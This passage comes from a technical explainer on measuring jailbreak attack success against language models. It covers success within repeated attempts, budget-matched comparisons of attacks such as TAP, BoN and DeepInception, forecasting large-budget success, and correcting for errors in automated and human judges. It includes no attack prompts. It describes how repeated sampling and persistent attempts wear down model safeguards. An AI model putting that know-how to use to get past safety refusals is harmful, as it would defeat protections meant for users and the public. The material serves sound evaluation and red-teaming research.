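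This formula describes a single objective. Applying it to the average rate for a whole list works only if every objective has the same rate. Suppose half the objectives have a rate of 20% and the other half have a rate of zero. The average is still 10% per attempt. Ten attempts succeed on 89% of the first half (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and on none of the rest, so success within ten attempts is 45%.

| Attempts per objective (invented data) | All objectives at 10% | Half at 20%, half at 0% | One in ten at 100%, the rest at 0% |
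|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 10% |

Converting an average rate per attempt into success within *k* attempts requires knowing how the objectives differ, but the average does set limits. For a given average, the formula gives the highest possible figure, because extra attempts add less on objectives that already have a high rate. The lowest possible figure is the average itself, which applies when attempts on each objective either always succeed or always fail. An average of 10% is therefore compatible with anything from 10% to 65% within ten attempts. An attacker who learns from failed attempts could exceed the upper limit, because their success rate would rise from one attempt to the next.

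The formula's result can be far higher than the observed success rate. In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. The formula gives a 67% chance of success within 200 attempts, but the attacker got through in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). In the computer-use test, the formula gives 66%, but the attacker got through in one of 14 scenarios (7%).

### The best of 392 responses against one

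Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two attack methods in which one method got far more attempts than the other. Huang and colleagues had tested both on Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, and reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an existing one. With their own method, they generated 392 responses to each request and judged only the one that a scoring model picked as best. With the existing method, they generated and judged a single response to each request.

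Even an attack that works only 1% of the time on some objective has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A success rate of just 0.56% per response on every request would be enough to produce the 0.89. Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but these two figures can't establish that. The existing method goes through 500 versions of its prompt before settling on one, so Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging 392 of those versions for a fairer comparison.

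They also ran their own experiments on Llama 2, using 100 requests and 49 combinations of settings, with 49 responses to each request under each combination. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures, while others went from almost zero to a small positive rate. If a request's success rate rises from 0% to 2% on a single attempt, its success rate within 49 attempts rises from 0% to 63%. The average single-attempt rate can therefore stay flat while the system becomes much easier to break with repeated attempts.

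Repeating a plain request can also work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per request, but sent the plain requests only once for their baseline, which had a success rate of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and succeeded at least once on 0.83 of them. The best of the 17 methods reached 0.88, and most stayed below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses.

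These models are old, so the figures don't show how safe current systems are. But the measurement effect occurs with any model whose responses vary. Nguyen and colleagues also found it when they repeated 50 plain requests. According to one of their judges, none succeeded with a single response from Llama 2, but half succeeded within 100 responses. They recommend giving the plain requests the same number of responses as the attack, to separate the benefit of the attack from the benefit of asking again.

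### Budgets that reverse a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks in their main experiment but did not give them all the same number of responses per request. On Vicuna, a small open model, an attack called rewriting succeeded on 64% of the requests with up to 25 responses each, while another, DeepInception, succeeded on 32% with one response each. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five responses per request, DeepInception came out ahead, with 66% to rewriting's 16%.

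The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the response limit, because rewriting also went from five separate searches to one and so had fewer starting points. Each revision in a search builds on the earlier ones, so a single search may never reach the prompts that worked before. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the reversal is statistically significant.

Luck in the individual results is still unlikely to explain the change in ranking. Even if the two attacks never succeeded on the same request, which is the least favourable assumption, the exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value of about 0.03 for the original gap and 0.0001 for the new one. The ranking probably did change, but nobody can tell how much of the change came from the number of responses and how much from their arrangement.

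A more systematic approach is to compare attacks at every budget up to some maximum. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol for this in *Fair ASR*. It measures the budget in target calls, meaning responses the attacker obtains from the system under attack, including refusals and responses from any warm-up phase. They chose this unit because every attack of this kind needs target calls, providers limit and monitor them, and outsiders can count them. By contrast, outsiders can only estimate how much computing a closed model uses.

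For each budget *B*, the protocol gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within *B* calls. He et al. re-tested 11 attacks this way. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 requests from HarmBench, an attack called TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for one called BoN. Within 100 calls, BoN succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

TAP's early lead, 121 requests to 87, is hard to attribute to chance. BoN's later lead is only 192 to 183, and its *p*-value could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.11, depending on how many requests both attacks failed on. It is therefore safer to conclude only that BoN caught up with TAP.

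Attacks that make the same number of target calls can still take different amounts of money and work. Some attacks use a second language model to write their prompts, and He and colleagues count those calls separately. They found no attack of this type that used few calls of both kinds. They acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out the length of the texts, the provider's prices and the time people spend developing prompts by hand. The protocol also doesn't yet cover attacks that take several turns of a conversation.

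### Stopping at the first success

Testers who measure success within *k* attempts usually stop working on an objective once an attempt succeeds, as He and colleagues do. This saves money without affecting the measure, because an objective first achieved on the third attempt counts as a failure for *k* = 1 and 2 and as a success for every larger *k*. But early stopping makes it easy to miscalculate the success rate per attempt.

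Suppose an attacker needs 1, 2, 3, 7 and 12 attempts to achieve five objectives (invented data). That is five successes in 25 attempts, so the rate per attempt is 20%. Averaging the separate rates for each objective (1/1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/7 and 1/12) would wrongly give 41%.

The mistake doesn't go away with more data. If every attempt has probability *p* and there is no cap on the number of attempts, the average of one divided by the attempts used tends towards

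Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ᵗ⁻¹/*t* = −*p* × ln *p* / (1 − *p*), summed over *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

For *p* = 20%, this is 0.2 × 1.609/0.8, or 40%, twice the true rate. If the first attempt at an objective succeeds, its rate is recorded as 100%, and the testers stop before any failures can lower it.

The correct success rate per attempt is the total number of successes divided by the total number of attempts, including attempts on objectives that were never achieved. Leaving out those objectives also inflates the rate. If the true rate is 20% and each objective is capped at ten attempts, the objectives that are achieved take 3.8 attempts on average, which would suggest a rate of 26%.

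When objectives differ in difficulty, even the correct count does not give the average of their success rates, because the hard ones use up more attempts. If half the objectives have a rate of 20%, half have a rate of 0%, and each is capped at ten attempts, about 6% of attempts will succeed, although the average rate is 10%. The share of first attempts that succeed avoids this problem because every objective contributes one attempt.

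On Llama 3.1 8B, BoN succeeded on 96.0% of requests and made 27.4 calls per request on average, counting 100 for each request that never succeeded. That is a success rate of 3.5% per call. If every request had that rate, five calls would have succeeded on 16% of requests, but they succeeded on 43.5%. Some requests must have been much easier than others. If a report gives the number of the first successful attempt for each objective, readers can see such differences and calculate the success rate within any *k* attempts up to the cap.

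### Forecasting a large budget from a small one

Testers who don't stop early can calculate success within *k* attempts for any *k* up to the number they made. If an objective has *c* successes in *n* attempts, its chance of success within *k* is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

the probability that *k* of the *n* attempts, picked at random, include a success. The average over the objectives is the estimate for the list. Strategy A's repeated results were 10, 10, 9, 6, 4 and 1 successes in ten attempts, which gives 85% within three attempts. Putting A's average rate of 67% into the simple formula would give 96%.

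For five attempts, the estimate is 91%, which is higher than the 83% union coverage of the five strategies in the original table. An attacker with five attempts per objective might therefore do as well by repeating A as by trying all five strategies.

Forecasting beyond *n* attempts takes a model of how the objectives differ. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose one called SABER. It assumes that the objectives' underlying rates follow a Beta distribution, and works in three steps:

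1. Make *n* attempts on each objective and count the successes.
2. Find the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution that makes those counts most probable.
3. Average 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ over that distribution to forecast success within *k* attempts.

The second step allows for chance in the counts. An objective with no successes in ten attempts might have a rate of 3%, and the fit takes this into account instead of setting the rate to zero. In the third step, the average has an exact form that uses the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions:

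success within *k* = 1 − Γ(*a* + *b*) Γ(*b* + *k*) / ( Γ(*b*) Γ(*a* + *b* + *k*) ).

For large *k*, the share of objectives still unbroken shrinks in proportion to *k*⁻ᵃ. The forecast therefore depends mostly on *a*, which reflects how many objectives have rates close to zero. A small *a* means that many do, and that further attempts bring slow progress. (The paper's section on budgets has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are right.)

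The version that did best in most of the tests starts from the success *sₙ* that the testers observed within *n* attempts:

success within *k* ≈ 1 − (1 − *sₙ*) × (*n*/*k*)ᵃ.

If attackers achieved 60% of objectives within ten attempts and *a* is 0.5, the forecast success rate within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 96%.

To test the method, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They then forecast success within 1,000 attempts from just 100 attempts per request. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and by 6 points in the worst case. (The paper's introduction gives the average as 1.25, but the 12 published errors average 1.66.)

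A simpler method, which puts each request's observed rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, was off by 12.04 points. It fails because it predicts a success rate of zero, however many attempts are made, for any request with no successes so far. A request with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attack would need to break a given share of the objectives. Using 200 attempts per objective, Feng and colleagues estimated that one attack would need 466 attempts to reach 95%, and the true number was 484. Their other two examples needed 320 and 223 attempts, so none of the three tested the method far beyond the 200 attempts in the data.

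### What a handful of objectives does to the forecast

The average error grew from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40, the smallest number Feng and colleagues tested. By their formula, the variance of the estimate of *a* is inversely proportional to the number of objectives, so the estimate's standard error with six would be about five times as large as with 159. That figure is optimistic, because the formula becomes unreliable when there are few objectives.

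In an invented example, six objectives are attempted ten times each, with 4, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 successes. The average success rate is 10%, and half of the objectives have at least one success. If the average is held at 10%, values of *a* from 0.2 to 2 all fit these counts about equally well: the counts are less than twice as probable under the best-fitting value as under the worst. But the forecast share of objectives with at least one success in 100 attempts ranges from 57% to 98%, depending on *a*.

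If the three objectives without a success can never be achieved, the true figure would be about 50%. A Beta distribution excludes this possibility because it implies that every objective will eventually be achieved. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that adds a separate share of unachievable objectives, but ten failures aren't enough to distinguish an unachievable objective from one that is achieved once in a hundred attempts.

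The Beta assumption is also harder to check in a small run. It passed a statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues attributed the other three to borderline results or to an excess of requests with rates near 0% or 100%. With six objectives, such a test would detect only the most extreme departures from a Beta distribution.

The paper's confidence interval for the forecast accounts for uncertainty in *a* but not in the starting share *sₙ*. That share is very uncertain in a small run. For example, the Wilson interval for 3/6 is 19% to 81%. When the forecast is wrong, it also tends to be too low, so a defender can't treat it as a worst case.

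Here too, adding objectives helps more than adding attempts. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of *a* from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 objectives. A team with six objectives would do better to report success within the number of attempts it made and leave out the forecast.

### How published rates state the number of attempts

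Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, labels its scores for chemical and biological misuse as the chance of a break "within one attempt". In November 2026 it gave GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% on the chemical test. The label prevents a common misreading, but the score doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed with repeated attempts. If attempts are independent and success rates are fixed, 1.4% on one attempt is compatible with anything from 1.4% to 51% within 50 attempts.

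The tracker also covers Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions, where each message from a participant counts as an attempt. Counting a ten-message conversation as one attempt instead of ten would give a higher success rate. One set of totals lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) achieved at least one break. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, and if every message had had a 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone who sent that many would have succeeded. Participants evidently differed a great deal in skill, persistence or choice of target.

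Anthropic's system cards give attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a prompt injection test on a system with a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every scenario had the same single-attempt rate, the attacks without safeguards would have reached 79% by the eighth attempt, so success rates probably differed widely between scenarios.

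The figures for 200 attempts match 11/14 and 8/14, and the computer-use test in the later card for Opus 5 had 14 scenarios. If this test also had 14, the Wilson intervals are 52% to 92% without safeguards and 33% to 79% with them. The apparent benefit of the safeguards would then be a net difference of three scenarios. The exact McNemar *p*-value for that difference is at least 0.25, however many attempts the attacker made on each scenario.

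## Errors in judging success

The calculations so far assume every verdict is correct, but judges make mistakes in both directions. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that the judge counts as successes. "Real" means according to the criterion the testers meant to apply, so neither rate has a clear meaning until someone writes that criterion down.

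If the underlying rate is α, a share α of the attempts really succeed, and the judge passes most of them. The remaining 1 − α fail, and the judge passes a few of those too. On average,

expected observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a comparison between two systems can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, both systems have an underlying rate of 0.5 and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the expected measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system (0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46), where most of the judge's errors are missed successes. On the second system, they imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% (0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60), and most of the errors are failures counted as successes.

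False positives distort results most when real successes are rare. If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a strategy that works 1% of the time would have an expected measured success rate of 10.8%, and only about one in twelve of its recorded successes would be real.

### False successes in a small run

If a system resists every attack and the judge has a false positive rate of 10%, six results have a 47% chance of including at least one false success (1 − 0.9⁶), and thirty results have a 96% chance. Thirty results would include three false successes on average, so the measured attack success rate would typically be about 10% when the true rate is zero.

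False positives inflate measures that need only one success per objective even more. With five strategies and the same judge, expected union coverage would be 41% even with no real successes. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar illustration for repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failures and its errors are independent, it will count 39.5% of objectives as achieved within 50 attempts, even if no attempt worked. Within 200 attempts, the figure would be 87%.

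If strategy C's only success in the invented run was mislabeled, correcting the label lowers C's rate from 17% to 0%. Union coverage also falls, from 83% to 67%, because no other strategy succeeded on objective 5. The run then contains no evidence that C can work.

### Correcting the observed rate

If the judge's error rates are known, one can solve the formula for α:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

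*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). It is a standard way to use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The next table applies it to the invented run, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%.

| Strategy (invented data) | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 71% |
| B and D | 33% | 29% |
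| C | 17% | 8% |
| E | 0% | −12.5% |
| All strategies | 30% | 25% |

E's corrected rate is negative, which is impossible. The formula subtracts the average number of false successes expected from six failures (0.6), but here the judge produced none, which happens 53% of the time. The usual remedy is to replace negative values with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when an observed rate is lower than the judge's false-positive rate.

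Clipping negative corrected rates to zero is harmless for a single strategy but biases an average upward. If no strategy ever worked, the corrected rates for six results would average zero before clipping and 6.6% after. In the table, setting E to zero would raise the average of the five strategies from 25% to 27.5%. Correcting the overall rate directly is better than averaging the clipped rates.

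### Why the correction adds uncertainty

Dividing by TPR − FPR widens the interval as well as changing the estimate. A's Wilson interval of 30% to 90% becomes 25% to 100%. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 40%, the divisor would be 0.3 and every interval would be more than three times as wide before clipping. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this divisor is small.

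That calculation still treats the judge's error rates as known. In practice somebody has to estimate them by labelling a sample of responses by hand and comparing the labels with the judge's verdicts. If the sample contains *m*₁ real successes and *m*₀ real failures, and the run has *n* independent results with an observed rate of *p*, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ ) / (TPR − FPR).

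Suppose the testers label 40 other responses and find 10 real successes and 30 failures. The judge identifies 9 of the successes but wrongly counts 3 of the failures as successes. The overall rate of 30% had a standard error of 8.4 points, ignoring clustering. Correcting the rate for the judge's errors raises the standard error to 10.5 points if the error rates are treated as known, and to 12.0 points if their uncertainty is included.

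The false-positive rate matters more than the true-positive rate here. The Wilson interval for 3/30 is 3% to 26%. A false-positive rate of 3% gives a corrected overall rate of about 31%, while 26% gives about 7%. When most attacks fail, the testers should therefore use most of their labels on failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the labels adaptively to shorten the interval.

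Methods that use the labels more efficiently help somewhat. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the labelled sample makes plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces scatter. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% in a version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, but an estimate from six results would still be imprecise.

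### How a judge can reverse a ranking

If the judge has the same error rates for two strategies, the expected gap between them is the real gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a real difference of 10 points appears as 8 points on average. The better strategy still scores higher on average.

Kaplan relies on a similar argument when he compares a model before and after a change. He reasons that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same on both sides, unless the change affects only things the judge fails to detect. This is plausible for two versions of one model answering the same questions, but less so for attack strategies, which can work by changing what the responses look like.

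The next table shows what can happen when the error rates differ.

| Strategy (invented data) | Underlying rate | TPR | FPR | Expected observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 30% | 80% | 5% | 27.5% |
| K | 20% | 90% | 25% | 38% |

H is the better strategy, but K looks better because the judge counts a quarter of K's failures as successes. More attempts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Applying one average correction to both strategies wouldn't help either, because the formula subtracts the same number from both rates and divides both by the same number, which preserves their order. Correcting the ranking requires estimating the judge's error rates separately for each strategy, using a labelled sample from each.

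Chouldechova and colleagues collect several signs that such differences are common. Researchers testing Claude 2.1 found that their judges often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. Another group found that success rates fell as the target model's responses got longer, possibly because the judge's errors depend on length. Strategies that confuse a model can also produce made-up answers that look harmful but aren't. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method.

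### The same attack in first and last place

Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight attacks with three judges. The first only checked for refusal phrases, the second was a classifier trained on human preferences between responses, and the third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed written scoring instructions. Each attack had 150 cases, 50 on each of three models.

The attack that translated requests into less widely spoken languages succeeded in 144 of the 150 cases according to the refusal-phrase judge, 94 according to the classifier, and 4 according to the language model. It ranked first of the eight attacks with the first two judges and last with the third.

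A judge that counts fewer translation attacks as successful may be more lenient on other attacks. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, the classifier counted no successes, while the language model counted 56. The judges may have applied different criteria or made different errors, and their disagreement alone can't show which was right.

Reading the responses provides better evidence. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed the 50 translation responses from Vicuna that a scoring model had selected for the classifier, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. At most 19 were real successes, but the classifier had passed 40, so at least 21 of those were false successes. The language model passed only three of the 50 and might have missed some real successes.

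The language model was also not fully independent of the attacks. The attack it ranked first had used Qwen3-30B to rephrase requests persuasively. The researchers therefore suggest judging the final results, where possible, with a different model from the one that guided the attack.

### What audits of automated judges found

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six published judges against human labels. One of the two datasets contained 330 responses to attacks, 73 of which people had labelled as successes. This dataset left out plain refusals, so the failures were harder than usual to recognise.

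A judge called JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on this set, but calling every response a failure would have been 78% accurate. The judge's precision, the share of its recorded successes that were real, was only 64.7%. Mu's figures imply that it found 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly counted 30 of the 257 failures as successes. It would therefore have reported a success rate of 26%, against a true 22%. The gap is small because the 18 successes it missed partly offset the 30 false ones. On similar responses with a real success rate of 1%, the same error rates would produce a reported rate of about 12%.

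The best judge, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions before scoring the response. It wrongly marked 3.9% of the failed attacks in this set as successes. Even at that rate, a run with thirty failed attacks would have a 70% chance of at least one false success, though the chance should be lower if many of the responses are plain refusals. Mu also notes that the developers of two of the judges, including JADES, created the two datasets and may have built similar assumptions into their judges and datasets.

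A judge can also err mainly by missing successes. Timm and colleagues checked the automated judge used in their search for universal jailbreaks against 600 human labels. It agreed with 89.0% of them, with a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a false-negative rate of 23.6%. At those rates, an attack would need to succeed about 98% of the time for its observed rate to average 75%, the threshold for counting it as universal. Their counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low if the judge missed successes from strong attacks as often as from weak ones. The error rates also varied by domain and model, so one correction for the whole leaderboard would not be enough.

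The most negative audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), used 6,642 human labels and concluded that judges perform little better than chance on attacked models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, one judge correctly classified 45% of one model's responses to plain requests and 58% of another's.

The conclusion is too broad, because people labelled only responses that an automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that judges find easy, and it left no way to count the successes that the first judge had missed. The audit is more informative about that judge's precision. By the paper's counts, people agreed that 1,437 of the flagged responses were harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside this number, apparently having swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.)

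The audit also found that false positives can change which attack looks best. In its main example, BoN, which makes up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. Each try is another chance for the judge to mark a harmless response as a success. The correction multiplies each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack, so it removes false successes but doesn't add successes the judge missed.

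Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a majority vote cannot remove an error that most of the judges share. For some kinds of request, the audit's judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong according to the human labels.

### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge

A provider may want to show that a system's failure rate is below some tolerance, using many automated verdicts and a few human labels. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for this purpose:

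1. Compare the judge with a small human-labelled sample to estimate its TPR and FPR.
2. Convert the tolerance into the rate the judge would report for a system exactly at that tolerance, using the formula for the expected observed rate.
3. Lower this threshold to allow for chance in both the verdicts and the estimated error rates.
4. Certify the system only if the judge's observed rate is below the lowered threshold.

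Suppose the tolerance is 25% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. A system exactly at the tolerance would then have an expected observed failure rate of 30%. With 10,000 verdicts and perfectly known error rates, a test at the 5% level would set the threshold for certification at 29.2%. But if the error rates are estimated from 100 human labels, 25 of them real failures of the system, the threshold falls to about 25.0%. That corresponds to a real failure rate of 18.8%, so the provider could not certify many systems that are below the tolerance.

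A system would pass certification on the 100 human labels alone if its observed failure rate were below about 17.9%. In this example, 10,000 automated verdicts therefore add almost nothing to the labels used to check the judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues derive a general condition for when the judge helps, which is easier to meet with a high TPR and a low FPR. They also found that other methods of combining human and automated labels often detected safe systems more reliably than their own test, but their test has the advantage of showing what kind of errors the judge makes.

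They describe the 5% limit on false certification as a guarantee for finite samples, but their bound includes extra terms that disappear only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may fail with fewer than about five calibration labels or with very rare failures. They also warn against choosing a judge with the same labels that later calibrate it, because the chosen judge may look best by chance.

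### Reading every response in a small run

A small run hardly needs a statistical correction for judge errors. Estimating the judge's error rates would take more labels than the thirty needed to label every result, and estimating them separately for five strategies would take several times as many. Two people can probably read thirty responses in an afternoon, and their labels replace the judge's verdicts, whereas a statistical correction only adjusts for them on average.

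The review should work roughly as follows:

1. Write down the success criterion before reading the responses, including how to treat partial or incorrect answers.
2. Remove the judge's verdicts and the names of the strategies and systems, then shuffle the responses.
3. Give two reviewers each plain objective with its response, and have them label all of them independently.
4. Ask a third person, who also doesn't know the strategy or the verdict, to settle any disagreements.
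5. Publish the final rates with the number of times the reviewers disagreed with each other and with the judge, in each direction.

Hiding the strategy from reviewers matters because a reviewer who knows that A is the leading strategy may be more inclined to count its borderline responses as successes. The blinding will be imperfect, since some strategies leave traces in the response, such as a fictional setting.

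Reviewing only the nine recorded successes can lower the success rate but not raise it. If the judge missed a quarter of real successes, as Timm and colleagues' judge nearly did, the other 21 responses could easily contain two or three more. Reviewing only the recorded successes could also make a ranking of strategies less accurate, if the judge wrongly records successes for one strategy and misses them for another.

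Larger projects have to limit how many responses get more than one human review. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, collected human labels for 11,100 responses. One person scored each response from 1 to 10. If that score and those of two AI judges differed by more than two points, two more people reviewed the response without seeing the AI scores. This is a reasonable way to save work, but a mistake that the first person shared with both AI judges would never reach a second reviewer. With thirty responses, a second person can review every one and avoid that risk.

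Human labels contain errors too. For the larger of Mu's two datasets, three people labelled each response as failed, partly successful or successful. Their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. If a single reviewer mislabels 5% of failures as successes, there is a 79% chance of at least one false success in thirty failures, so a second reviewer is worthwhile.

Reviewers will still disagree on some responses because the criterion doesn't settle them, and forcing a verdict would hide this. If they can't agree on one of A's four successes, the report should give A's rate as "3/6 or 4/6, depending on one disputed response". Counting that response as a failure would also weaken the comparison with E, raising the exact McNemar *p*-value from 0.125 to 0.25.

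When a run has thousands of attempts, reviewers can still read the successes that decide whether an objective counts as achieved, along with a random sample of failures from each strategy. If they read 60 randomly chosen failures and find no missed successes, then by the rule of three, up to about 5% of the recorded failures could still be real successes, or up to about 100 in a run with 2,000 recorded failures.
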